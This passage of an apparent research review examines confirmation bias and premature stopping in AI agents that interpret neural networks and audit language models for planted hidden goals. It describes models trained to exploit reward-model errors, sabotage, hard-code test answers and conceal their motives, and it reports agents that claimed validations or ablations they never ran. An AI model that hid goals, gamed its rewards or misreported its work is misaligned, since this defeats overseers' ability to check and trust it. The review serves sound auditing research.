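MAIA's instructions may also have contributed, although the researchers do not discuss this. The prompt calls for very specific descriptions, such as "dogs running on the grass" instead of "dog". Under the prompt for a related task, which the researchers call similar to the one for describing neurons, MAIA should update its hypothesis only if activations are higher than in earlier experiments. An agent that followed this rule would revise its hypothesis after a record activation but not after a neuron failed to respond, even when that failure refuted the hypothesis. The tool that logs experiments can also add a reminder to keep experimenting, but only when activations fall below a threshold set by the top dataset images.

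These cues could lead even an unbiased agent to an overly specific label. Stopping early was still a mistake, because the prompt also asked for confirmation in multiple experiments. Rewording the instructions would be easy to test and might remove some failures that look like flaws in the model's reasoning.

Rott Shaham and colleagues did not measure how often MAIA fails in this way. They write "sometimes" and "in some scenarios" and show one example, so the rate could be one run in five or one in a hundred.

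### Other failures in the appendix

The appendix also describes faulty image tools, and trials that used two weaker models, LLaVA-NeXT (an open model) and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, in place of GPT-4V. The table assigns each failure to a stage of the agent's loop.

| What happened | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|
| MAIA wrote its label after one underwater image | Stopping, and giving one result too much weight |
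| The image tools failed at requests such as replacing a person with a vase, which sometimes misled MAIA | The evidence itself, and reading if the error was visible |
| Gemini reported an activation of 14.21 for a picture of a cat that nobody had generated | Reading: it invented a result |
| Gemini and LLaVA tended to describe the images instead of updating their hypotheses | Reading |
| Both generated "a dog standing on the grass", an example copied from the tool instructions | Choosing tests |
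| LLaVA received several images in a row and concentrated on the last | Reading |

The only fault in the appendix's choice of tests is the copied dog, which both models could have copied without favouring a hypothesis about dogs. The appendix therefore has no example of an agent choosing tests that protect its hypothesis.

In another task, MAIA often ran tests that could refute its answer. The researchers had trained a network to recognise four dog breeds from computer-generated images in which each breed tended to appear against a particular background. MAIA had to decide which of 50 neurons responded to a single breed, whatever the background. The prompt required MAIA to run more experiments if it found any contrary evidence, and to reject the neuron if it was unsure. MAIA often tested all four breeds in different settings, and when the images that activated the neuron most shared a background,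 it checked whether the background mattered.

MAIA kept 22 neurons. A classifier that used only those scored 83.7% on generated images with the breeds and backgrounds re-paired, compared with 73.1% for the original network. When the researchers instead selected neurons using GPT-4V's captions of the top images, the score was 69.0%. MAIA also uses GPT-4V, so this suggests that the experiments helped. However, the task is easier than open-ended description because the prompt named all the breeds and backgrounds, and MAIA did not have to think of rival explanations itself.

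### How a faulty image can confirm a false hypothesis

Suppose MAIA is studying the synthetic neuron that responds to a dog only when a leash is present. MAIA hypothesizes that the neuron responds to all dogs, and tests this by prompting the image generator for a dog without a leash. The generator draws one with a leash anyway, the neuron fires, and MAIA concludes that leashes don't matter. MAIA chose a good test and read the neuron's activation correctly, but the faulty image made the result support the wrong hypothesis.

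This scenario is hypothetical, but Rott Shaham and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion was unreliable with negative instructions, such as a request for a flagpole without a flag. The image editor sometimes failed to remove an object or removed the wrong one. The researchers therefore told MAIA to request replacements, such as a plain shirt in place of the bow tie, but the tools still failed occasionally.

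The damage depends on how often the tool fails. If "all dogs" and "dogs with leashes" are equally likely at first, and the generator adds an unwanted leash 30% of the time, then seeing the neuron fire makes "all dogs" only 77% likely (odds of 1 to 0.3). An agent that trusts the generator would treat "all dogs" as confirmed. Three such images would raise the probability to 97% if the errors were independent, but it would stay at 77% if the generator either always or never adds a leash to this prompt.

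The picture shows the leash, but the highlighting makes it harder to see. This kind of synthetic neuron highlights only the dog, so the leash may be in the darkened part of the image.

Better image tools helped on most networks. When the researchers replaced Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, the mean activation on images matching MAIA's labels rose from 3.56 to 4.64 for ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 for CLIP, but fell from 1.98 to 1.88 for DINO. They concluded that MAIA's tools, rather than its ability to use them, limit its performance. The underwater case doesn't fit that conclusion, because the generator produced a usable image and MAIA stopped too soon.

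### A describer that does not know the hypothesis

To limit confirmation bias, Rott Shaham and colleagues let MAIA pass images to a new instance of GPT-4V that has not seen the earlier experiments. This instance can describe the highlighted part of each image, or what several images have in common. The method is similar to blinding in a human experiment, where the person rating the results does not know which result the experimenter expects.

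The describer has no hypothesis to confirm, so if a supposed dog neuron fires for a cat, it should report a cat. But if MAIA shows the neuron only dogs, the describer will correctly report dogs and can't point out that MAIA hasn't tested a cat. It also does not control when MAIA stops. It would probably not have prevented the underwater error either, since an accurate description of that image would still mention the water.

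The describer is also optional. The researchers observed that MAIA used it when earlier hypotheses had failed or when images were complex. An agent may never use it after a test that seems to support its hypothesis, although confirmation bias would do the most harm then. The describer could also miss the leash, because it concentrates on the highlighted region.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the describer helps. The ablation study, which changed parts of the system to see how performance shifted, tested top images alone, generated images alone and a different image generator, but not MAIA without the describer. Researchers could run the agent on the 85 synthetic neurons with and without the describer to see whether it improves the labels, and check the logs to see whether MAIA explained away fewer counterexamples with it.

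### Work on MAIA since 2024

Later researchers have reused MAIA more than they have studied its biases. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts its tools for a newer agent. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), researchers had to rerun MAIA for about 10 neurons in one network and 20 in another because the first run produced no description. An overly specific label is harder to spot than a missing one because it looks like a finished answer, so researchers have no obvious reason to run the agent again.

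The evidence an agent receives may matter as much as its reasoning. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, uses images from both ends of the activation range, so the model also has evidence of what the neuron does not respond to. It also prompts the model to identify which properties can change without altering the response much. For MAIA's underwater image, that would have meant checking whether the water mattered. The study gives the language model text instead of images, because vision-language models struggle to compare many images at once. MAIA may therefore misjudge what its 15 top images have in common simply because the comparison is hard.

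In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) recommend agents like MAIA for naming the concepts that an image classifier uses. They first reduce thousands of candidate concepts to a few dozen, which makes it practical to run more tests on each. They still want a person to check the names, partly because a classifier can rely on a correctly named concept for the wrong reason.

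## Agents studying attention heads and sparse features in language models

The FIND agents and MAIA ran on models from 2023. Two studies from 2026 show how newer models behave when they investigate parts of a language model. In one, an agent explains attention heads whose roles human researchers had already described. In the other, agents search a large collection of features for the one that best matches a given concept. In both studies, the researchers compare the agents' answers with human labels, some of which are doubtful, rather than with planted answers.

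### An agent that explains circuits

A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one task inside a network. A well-known circuit in GPT-2, a small language model, performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers described this circuit in 2022 and reported that some of its attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from that name, and a third group, the name movers, copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

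Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the 143 components of six published circuits, one at a time. The agent can see which earlier words a head attends to and which next words the head's output favours. It can also replace the head's output with the output from a different sentence and measure how the prediction changes. The prompt requires the agent to use this last technique, called activation patching, which tests whether the head affects the prediction.

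In each round, the agent analyses the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and designs experiments to test which is most plausible. The agent's instructions are to design experiments that "refine or falsify" the hypotheses. When it thinks its hypothesis "is proved", it stops and writes a final version of it. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component, so it had about as many chances to revise its hypotheses as GPT-4 had on FIND.

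As a baseline, the researchers gave the same Claude model a fixed set of results and had it write an explanation in a single pass. GPT-5 then assigned every explanation to one of the published roles. The agent did about as well as the baseline, and neither consistently matched the human researchers.

### Tests on new sentences

The published run for head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), one of the name movers, suggests that the agent's experiments were of some use despite the equal scores. In the first results, the head put more than 80% of its attention on the person who was not giving anything. The agent proposed five explanations, including that the head finds the recipient of a gift, that it finds whoever is not acting, whatever the verb, and that it simply attends to names early in the text.

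The agent then wrote sentences for which these explanations predict different attention patterns. In "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", nobody gives anything, and Michael, who isn't the one acting, is named second. If the head attends to Michael, it isn't limited to sentences about giving and doesn't simply attend to the first name.

Another test was weaker than the agent's description of it. The agent wanted to see whether the order of the names mattered, but the recipient still came first in both sentences it wrote. In "Kenneth and Ryan went to the house. Ryan gave a ring to", for example, the recipient is Kenneth. A head that attends to the first name would have produced the same result as one that attends to the recipient.

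The agent also tried sentences about companies and celestial bodies, and concluded that the head responds only to human names. These sentences were hard negatives, since a company sending a proposal to a client resembles a person giving a gift to a friend. They revealed a limit that the original sentences could not, because those were all about people. The final report also claimed that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which no experiment had tested.

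GPT-5's scoring gave no credit for the extra precision because the judge only had to choose among the two to seven published roles for that circuit. Knowing that the head attends to the recipient is probably enough to choose "name mover", and the single-pass baseline had this information too. Haklay and colleagues make a similar point about scores that ignore the research process. They show several tests of this kind but do not count how often the agent's tests could have refuted its leading hypothesis. The evidence that the agent tests its ideas well therefore comes from selected examples, without a measured gain in accuracy.

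### The "previous-token" head

The published roles can also be wrong or incomplete. In another small model, Pythia-160M, earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 texts from a large general collection and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

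The label still has some value, because a head that attended at random to one of dozens of earlier tokens would land on the previous one far less often. The earlier researchers had also described the head's role in the IOI task, not in general text. But as a general description, the label fails on more than half of the texts, and an agent that reported this accurately could lose points for disagreeing with the published label.

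Haklay and colleagues found a similar problem in a task where a model tracks which object is in which box. Earlier work had labelled 40 attention heads as retrieving the correct object. In a test on 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 gave the correct object the most attention in more than half of the examples, and one did so in 2%.

Another measure needs no human labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the network's output, so heads in the same group should be more interchangeable than heads in different groups. On a scale where higher is better, the human grouping of GPT-2's IOI heads scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28. For a task about coloured objects, the human grouping scored 0.02 and the agent's averaged 0.01. This measure can show that two heads belong together, but not whether what the agent wrote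 about them is correct.

### A recalled finding as an early hypothesis

When an agent agrees with a published label, the paper may have been in its training data. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without experiments or web access. The answer they published assigns 16 of the circuit's 18 heads to their published roles and also contains two wrong entries. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

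An agent with this knowledge can have a hypothesis before its first experiment. It may recognise the sentence about Mary and John, remember that head 9.9 is a name mover and plan its tests around that label. If it also interprets the results to fit the label, it is showing confirmation bias.

An agent can reasonably favour a published finding at the start and keep it after one unexpected result. But if the agent still keeps it after several clear counterexamples, it is no longer treating the finding as a hypothesis.

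Recall of a published circuit is hard to detect from a run. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the IOI task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's vocabulary, although one single-pass explanation used the term "name mover". Both systems also made mistakes on a circuit that Claude could largely recite. For the task with objects in boxes, Claude said it did not know the published circuit, but it guessed a similar algorithm. A plausible early hypothesis can therefore come from general knowledge of how such circuits tend to work, which a test of the model's memory of a paper would not detect.

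### Scrambling the evidence

To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results on the IOI task. They shuffled the numbers in each result, so that attention weights, for example, ended up on the wrong words. They then gave the agent a weighted average of the true and shuffled results. Accuracy barely changed until the shuffled result had more than 70% of the weight, then fell substantially. The single-pass baseline showed the same pattern.

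Moderate noise did little damage, which the researchers say may be because Claude relied on memory or recovered the true pattern despite the noise.

A rough calculation suggests that an agent could have recovered the pattern by comparing ten sentences. In one sentence, head 9.9 put 81% of its attention on the recipient, Joseph. At α = 0.7, Joseph keeps about 25% and a randomly chosen word gets about 57%, so this result would be misleading on its own. But if each result is shuffled separately, the false peak falls on a different kind of word each time, while the recipient keeps about a quarter of the attention in every sentence.

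The drop in accuracy at high noise is easier to interpret. An agent that recited the published roles, or explained away every result that contradicted its memory, would have stayed accurate even when its results were completely shuffled. Haklay and colleagues conclude that memorisation alone cannot explain the agent's performance.

Random noise does not support any particular alternative hypothesis, so a harder test would give the agent a different head's results whenever it asked about head 9.9. The evidence would then be coherent but contradict the head's published role as a name mover. If the agent still reported a name mover, that would show it had relied on what it remembered instead of its experiments.

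### Circuits with a planted answer

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) provided the ground truth that the published circuits lack. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, they used 84 small networks derived from short programs, in which the role of each of 163 components is known. They left out the IOI task because an agent might remember it.

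Their agent tests one hypothesis at a time. Before each test, it writes down which results would support or refute the hypothesis. A refuted hypothesis goes back into the prompt, and the agent proposes another. If the results support the hypothesis, the agent moves on to the next component. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best model at choosing among five possible roles. It was right for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Descriptions in words did less well, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1.

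Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models' first hypotheses usually fitted their observations. More of the failures came later, from incomplete test plans, code errors and hypotheses that the agent never resolved. For example, only 52% of GPT-5.4's code runs finished without an error. Such errors can leave a wrong hypothesis uncorrected even without confirmation bias. The procedure also permits premature stopping, because the agent needs only one supportive validation and does not have to state a competing hypothesis.

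An agent may also report a validation that tests nothing. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about checking the work of such agents, Chenhao Tan (2025) described an agent that "validated" a finding by looking up whether a component was in the list it had been given. Agents also claimed to have run ablation studies, which remove a component to see what changes, when their code contained none. Requiring a causal test, as Haklay and colleagues did, therefore helps only if someone checks that the agent ran the test and that the test could have failed.

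### Finding one feature among 131,072

A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites the activations h at one layer of a model as a combination of features. It approximates them as h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature and each z is how strongly that feature responds. Researchers call the features sparse because most of the z values are zero on any text. Steering means adding a multiple of one feature's direction to h while the model writes. If the feature represents Portuguese, steering with it should push the model towards writing in Portuguese.

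*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual task: the agent gets a concept, such as cats, Portuguese or tax filing, and has to find the feature that best represents it. There are 20 tasks on Google's Gemma-2-9B, each with 131,072 features to choose from. The agent writes its own texts and can check which features respond most to them or how strongly particular candidates respond. Its hypothesis is that a candidate responds to the concept and to little else. It submits one feature when it decides it is ready, within 60 minutes.

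The overall score is the average of rank, selectivity and steering. Rank compares how prominently the submitted feature and a reference feature chosen by experts respond to texts about the concept. Selectivity measures how well the submitted feature separates those texts from others, including hard negatives such as English sentences about Portuguese. Steering measures how much of the concept appears in the model's writing when the feature is added. The expert features scored 85.56 overall. The table gives the agents' scores and their average behaviour per run.

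| Agent | Overall score | Requests | Texts written | Features tested | Runs that searched again after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 4.9 | 38.9 | 32.0 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 8.9 | 77.6 | 80.2 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 6.8 | 51.2 | 13.6 | 37% |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 8.6 | 62.2 | 51.6 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 5.0 | 37.5 | 16.1 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 20.7 | 83.4 | 67.3 | 88% |
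| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 8.0 | 115.1 | 20.2 | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 4.9 | 51.4 | 22.8 | 25% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 5.3 | 32.5 | 40.0 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 8.1 | 87.9 | 21.9 | 63% |

The gap of almost 20 points between Kimi K3 and the experts is weak evidence of how well agents test hypotheses. About nine points come from steering, which the agents could not try during their search because they could only measure activations. Another nine come from rank. Only two come from selectivity, the part that an agent's contrasting texts test most directly.

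### Contrasts that ruled out a candidate

When Claude Opus 5 looked for a feature for cats, the feature that responded most to a sentence about a sleeping cat scored 32.92. Opus 5 then tested this candidate on phrases that contain the letters "cat" but aren't about cats, rather than seeking confirmation from more sentences about cats. The candidate scored 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter", which showed that it was responding to the letters. Opus 5 instead submitted the expert feature, which scored 30.96 on the sleeping cat sentence, 1.27 on "Copycat killer" and zero on "Catalytic converter".

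Further positive tests also led GPT-5.6 Sol to reject a candidate in its search for a Portuguese feature. The candidate scored 33.83 on a passage about Sunday mornings, while the feature Sol finally chose scored 7.04. But on a Portuguese request for a restaurant table, the candidate scored zero and Sol's choice scored 6.62. Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and Luna all submitted the candidate that Sol had rejected. It did not respond to one of the eight Portuguese sentences in the final evaluation, and steering with it produced no Portuguese.

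These cases count against the general claim that language-model agents only look for confirmation. The agents invented hard negatives without seeing the benchmark's own, and gave up candidates that had looked best at first. But this may be easier when an agent is searching for a feature than when it is explaining one. A searching agent doesn't have to think of the rivals itself, as in MAIA's dog-breed task, and it can drop a candidate without concluding that its description was wrong.

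### Counterexamples that agents passed over

An agent can design a good contrast and still fail to use the result. In its own search for a Portuguese feature, Opus 5 wrote the same short passage in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature it submitted scored 3.81 on the Portuguese version and 4.50 on the English one. Tan and colleagues treat this as a failure to interpret evidence. Like the misplaced drop in the FIND transcript, it may have been a slip rather than bias.

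GLM-5.2's search for a feature about clinical symptoms is a more likely example of confirmation bias. The agent rejected one feature because it also responded to texts about hospital administration and drugs, and another because it responded more to a customer complaint than to symptoms. It then submitted a feature that scored 70.25 on the history of a patient with no symptoms, an accountant who doesn't smoke. In its report, GLM-5.2 dismissed this response as negligible.

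The agent held the features it rejected to a stricter standard than the feature it chose. It had to submit something, and the least flawed candidate might have been a sensible choice, but its report should then have described the flaw. The steering test supports the view that the feature tracks the format of medical records. When the researchers steered Gemma with the feature and asked it to introduce itself, it answered as a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes.

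Tan and colleagues report that agents frequently misinterpret measurements, but they give individual cases rather than a rate. A researcher could calculate a rate from the benchmark's records by checking, in each of the 600 runs, whether the submitted feature had responded more strongly to one of the agent's own controls than to the concept.

### When agents submitted

Agents that searched for longer did not score higher. Across the ten agents, the overall score has a rank correlation of about −0.2 with the number of texts and about −0.05 with how often the agent returned to searching. With so few agents, neither correlation differs reliably from zero. Kimi K3, which had the highest score, seldom searched again after testing its candidates. A short run is therefore poor evidence of premature stopping unless it is clear which rival hypothesis the agent left untested.

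Sonnet 5 shows a clearer sign of this. In 21 of its 60 runs, the agent retrieved the expert feature as a candidate but never tested it directly and submitted a different one. Opus 5 did this in only 5 runs. The two models still submitted the expert feature about equally often, in 24 and 25 runs, because Opus 5 tested and rejected it in 27 others.

Repeated runs also suggest that the evidence was often not enough to determine the answer. Each agent attempted every task three times. The share of tasks on which an agent submitted the same feature all three times ranged from 20% for GLM-5.2 to 55% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some concepts may have several equally good features, which would explain part of the disagreement between runs.

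An agent may also continue for too long. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to describe sparse features. In several runs it reached a correct explanation partway through, kept refining it and finished with a worse one. In one run it rephrased its explanation 45 times, trying to improve its score by 2%, without running another experiment. They also observed that the agent kept refining bad hypotheses when it should have started again, a problem that is closer to confirmation bias and that extra time would not have fixed.

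### How good are the expert references?

Opus 5's 27 rejections of the expert feature were not necessarily mistakes. In Sol's tests, the expert feature for Portuguese scored 33.67 on an English text about the Portuguese language but 20.96 on the Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings. In a test by Opus 4.8, it scored 45.58 on a French text about Brazil. An agent would have had good reason to reject the feature for responding to the topic as well as the language, but doing so would usually have lowered the agent's rank score. Sol chose a different feature, which steered slightly better than the expert's (88.75 against 85.00) and separated the evaluation texts perfectly, but its rank score was 3.97 out of 200.

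The experts also had an advantage because, for most concepts, Tan and colleagues checked the expert features on the evaluation texts that they later used to score the agents. The agents never saw these texts. The expert selectivity score of 98.92 is therefore probably higher than it would be on new texts.

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared their agent with human experts on explanations of 27 features. They scored each explanation by how well a language model could use it to predict the feature's activations. The human experts averaged 67.6%, the agent 81.6% and an automated single-pass method 83.8%. The experts scored lower partly because the scoring penalised careful answers. For a feature that responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date", the human explanation covered all three phrases and scored 59% on one of the tests, while the automated method's explanation mentioned only "so far" and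 scored 97.5%.

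## Agents looking for a behaviour planted in a language model

The agents described so far studied one component at a time, which someone had already chosen for them. In an alignment audit, an agent gets a whole language model and has to find out whether training gave the model a hidden goal or habit. As in FIND, experimenters can plant what the agent has to find. But nobody tells the agent what kind of behaviour to look for, and it can spend a long time on the wrong idea.

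### One goal behind many habits

Developers often train a chat model with the help of a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in March 2025, Anthropic trained a model to write whatever reward models score highly, including answers they overrate. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about 52 of these scoring errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general goal instead of 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it never to admit its reasons.

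The model's habits, such as recommending bottled water and adding chocolate to savoury recipes, look unrelated. An agent that settles on "this model promotes bottled water" has a true hypothesis that is much too narrow, and every further question about drinks will confirm it. To find the goal, the agent has to ask about other subjects and work out what the habits have in common.

Four months later, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presented an agent that tries to do this. The agent, a version of Claude, can chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one published example, it formed the bottled-water hypothesis using an interpretability tool, checked it and wrote "BINGO!" The check was a real test because it could have failed, but passing it did not reveal the model's goal.

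The investigator found the goal in 13% of runs when working alone under realistic conditions. In the original exercise, three of four human teams had found it. The 13% figure may overstate how well the agent would do on an unfamiliar model, because Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same planted goal.

Anthropic writes that the agent "struggles with fixating on early hypotheses", but its summary doesn't include the number of runs in which this happened. That number can't be inferred from the low success rate, because other faults could also make a run fail. Anthropic reports that agents lost track of long investigations, and Boyer (2025), in reading-group slides on *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, lists a failure to page through long tool results.

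### A run that dropped its first hypothesis

Anthropic also released full transcripts, and in one of them the agent revised its explanation instead of fixating on it. By turn 30, the agent had attributed the odd behaviour to a commercial bias from reward-model training. Around turn 126, it searched the training data and found a fictional study of such biases. By turn 132, it had a new, nearly correct hypothesis, that the model had trained on invented research documents.

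The agent then continued for almost 650 turns and moved further from the truth. At turn 738 it noticed the same habits in conversations about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting. It reasoned that no study of reward models would cover these subjects, and concluded that the model had trained on coordinated fabrications in nearly every field of knowledge. But a model that has learned to add atomic numbers to the names of chemical elements will presumably also do so in conversations about beekeeping, so the narrower hypothesis predicted the result that the agent took as evidence against it. The model had also invented athletes and scientists, but language models make such errors without any special training.

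Some of the agent's evidence was weak for another reason. The agent found that instructions could suppress every habit, and took this as proof that the habits came from training content. But an instruction to stop recommending bottled water would probably work wherever the habit came from, so this test couldn't distinguish the agent's conclusion from the narrower hypothesis. The final report lists 139 behaviours, but the researchers planted only 52 errors, so at least 87 entries must be repeats, side effects or mistakes.

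The agent gave its conclusion 95% confidence and said it was done. This is premature stopping, even after 780 turns, because the narrower hypothesis still fitted the results. We can't tell from one transcript how often other runs ended this way.

### Why pooling runs can help

To counter early fixation, Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate from 13% to 42%.

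All the runs start from the same state, but the agents' questions soon differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. One agent may find the habit involving bottled water, and another the one involving chocolate. If each agent sticks to its first idea, they settle on different explanations. An agent that reads all the reports can see that the model being tested has many seemingly unrelated habits and look for a common cause, which no agent had reason to do from its own run alone.

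According to Boyer, the pooled agent starts from ten randomly chosen reports. If 13% of reports are correct, the chance that at least one of the ten is correct is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. The pooled agent answered correctly in 42% of its attempts, so on these assumptions it was given a correct report and still answered wrongly in at least 33% of them. This isn't very surprising, since a correct report would usually come with eight or nine wrong ones, which may be worded just as confidently.

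The improvement also doesn't prove that fixation was the main problem, because pooling helps with any fault that affects only some runs, such as losing track of the evidence. A better test would give a single agent as many turns as the pooled runs had in total. If that agent still did much worse, the benefit would have to come from the fresh starts. Researchers outside Anthropic could try this, because the company has released an open version of the model with the planted behaviour, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

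Pooling can't correct a wrong first guess that every run makes. Suppose a model becomes more enthusiastic with each message, and all ten agents take this for flattery and look no further. The outer agent that pools their findings then reads ten reports of flattery. Their agreement looks like replication but adds almost nothing to the first report, and the outer agent may end up more confident in the wrong answer than any single run was. Giving each run a different starting hypothesis might prevent this, as might having the outer agent test the minority reports instead of counting votes.

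### AuditBench

A single planted goal gives limited evidence about how agents fail. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally. The team taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in total.

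The investigator runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, the same small model that Parkhamchuk and Payne used. Sheshadri and colleagues explain in a post about the benchmark that it keeps a log and a list of candidate behaviours. It can always chat with the model under study, and in 12 of the 13 conditions it has one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten predictions, and the run succeeds if any of them is right. There were 16 runs for each model in each condition, or 11,648 in all.

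These success rates can't show whether an agent would report its answer early, because the researchers keep prompting it to continue until it has used up its budget. The rates also miss some cases of fixation, because an agent with a favourite hypothesis can still include the right answer among its nine other predictions.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
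| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Transcripts collected by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer, which it then continues. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In text completion, it continues raw text outside the chat format. Honesty steering changes the model's activations to push it towards honest answers.

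### Evidence the agents did not collect

The first three tools gave the agent almost no advantage when it wrote its own prompts, but a large one when a second model wrote many varied prompts for it. The agent had the same means of reaching the hidden behaviour in both cases, so agents often failed because they didn't collect the evidence available to them.

One reason is that the agents often didn't use their tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents with text completion never called it in two thirds of runs. Agents writing their own text-completion prompts succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the version with a second model reliably exposed in document-trained models. If a third of these runs used the tool, fewer than half of that third can have succeeded, so the agents probably also used it badly. With prefilling, they often supplied words that the model would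 likely have produced anyway, which made the test uninformative.

This resembles the narrow search in FIND more than confirmation bias. The agents asked uninformative questions, but nothing suggests that they chose the questions to protect a hypothesis.

Some agents followed up useful evidence well when they got it. The model that favours Anthropic's researchers behaves normally until a user mentions working there, so an agent with only the chat tool rarely sees anything odd. When agents had user sampling and a second model wrote the prompts, the tested model produced messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agents then compared how it treated staff from different AI companies, a test that could have refuted the suspicion of favouritism. On the two versions with weaker training against confession, they found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for one and 14 of 16 for the other.

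### Evidence the agents had but did not use

In other runs, the agents already had evidence pointing to the planted behaviour. One such behaviour is hard-coding the answers to a programming problem's tests and presenting the result as a real solution. An interpretability tool showed the agents features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. They asked generic questions about puzzles and code but never tested for hard-coded answers.

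Another model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Summaries from Petri described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and missed the behaviour. A long conversation that gave the model no opinion to agree with would have helped to distinguish the two. The agents clearly neglected evidence, but calling this confirmation bias would also require knowing whether they kept the sycophancy hypothesis after results contradicted it, which the published account doesn't report.

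Petri also influenced which tests the agents chose. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, they used the questions to check ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents otherwise almost never raised. Reading the summaries can't explain the drop in questions, because tool outputs don't count towards the 25,000-token limit. Whether Petri helped depended on the behaviour. Agents with Petri found the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without it, but they found the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 runs, compared with 17 without it.

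Of the failures in AuditBench, this one comes closest to confirmation bias in choosing tests, because a hypothesis taken from someone else narrowed the search. Following a lead is still reasonable, so a count of what agents did when the first few checks found nothing would be more informative than the success rate.

Honesty steering did harm in a different way, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agents spent their effort on these false leads. An unbiased investigator could make the same mistake, much as MAIA could draw the wrong conclusion from a faulty image.

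Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, give a clearer example of unused evidence. They planted a tendency to sabotage Anthropic in three models, without training them to hide it. The automated auditor alone caught only one of the three. A person who read the transcripts that the auditor had scored highest found signs of sabotage in the other two, and did not flag either of two harmless models. The auditor had therefore collected the evidence and scored it highly. Three models are too few to estimate how often auditors miss such evidence, and the two misses don't show whether the auditor favoured some other explanation.

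### Do tools that read internals help?

In the 2025 study, Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to finding the planted goal. AuditBench gives weaker support for the interpretability tools. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, five tools that read or change the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding conversation-trained models, the rate was about 34% with or without them. With the stronger training, the average success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone, but each chat-only rate comes from only 224 runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

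One document-trained model argues against AI regulation when a specific law comes up, and how often agents found this behaviour depended heavily on the form of the evidence. With chat alone, they found it in 1 of 16 runs. A list of active sparse-autoencoder features, including some about AI governance, raised this to 8. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14. The feature tool uses the same 50 prompts every time, so the eight runs that failed with it probably had access to much the same list as the eight that succeeded. But prefilling and text completion with a second model each reached 15 of 16 without reading any internals.

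The two studies could disagree because Anthropic's 2025 agent was able to search documents that practically described the planted goal, while AuditBench offered no such search. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite work by Minder and colleagues, whose agent compared activations from before and after fine-tuning and inferred the subject of the training much better than agents that only used prompts. They caution that such narrow training leaves unusually readable traces, so tools that work on planted behaviours may do less well on those that arise by accident.

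Some newer tools are designed to get the answer from the model itself. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes introspection adapters, introduced in April 2026, which train a model to report what it learned during fine-tuning. An agent would still have to test such a report. In the 781-turn transcript, the model under study listed its own biases without being asked, and the agent found that some of them, including a supposed preference for the colour red, never appeared in the model's behaviour.

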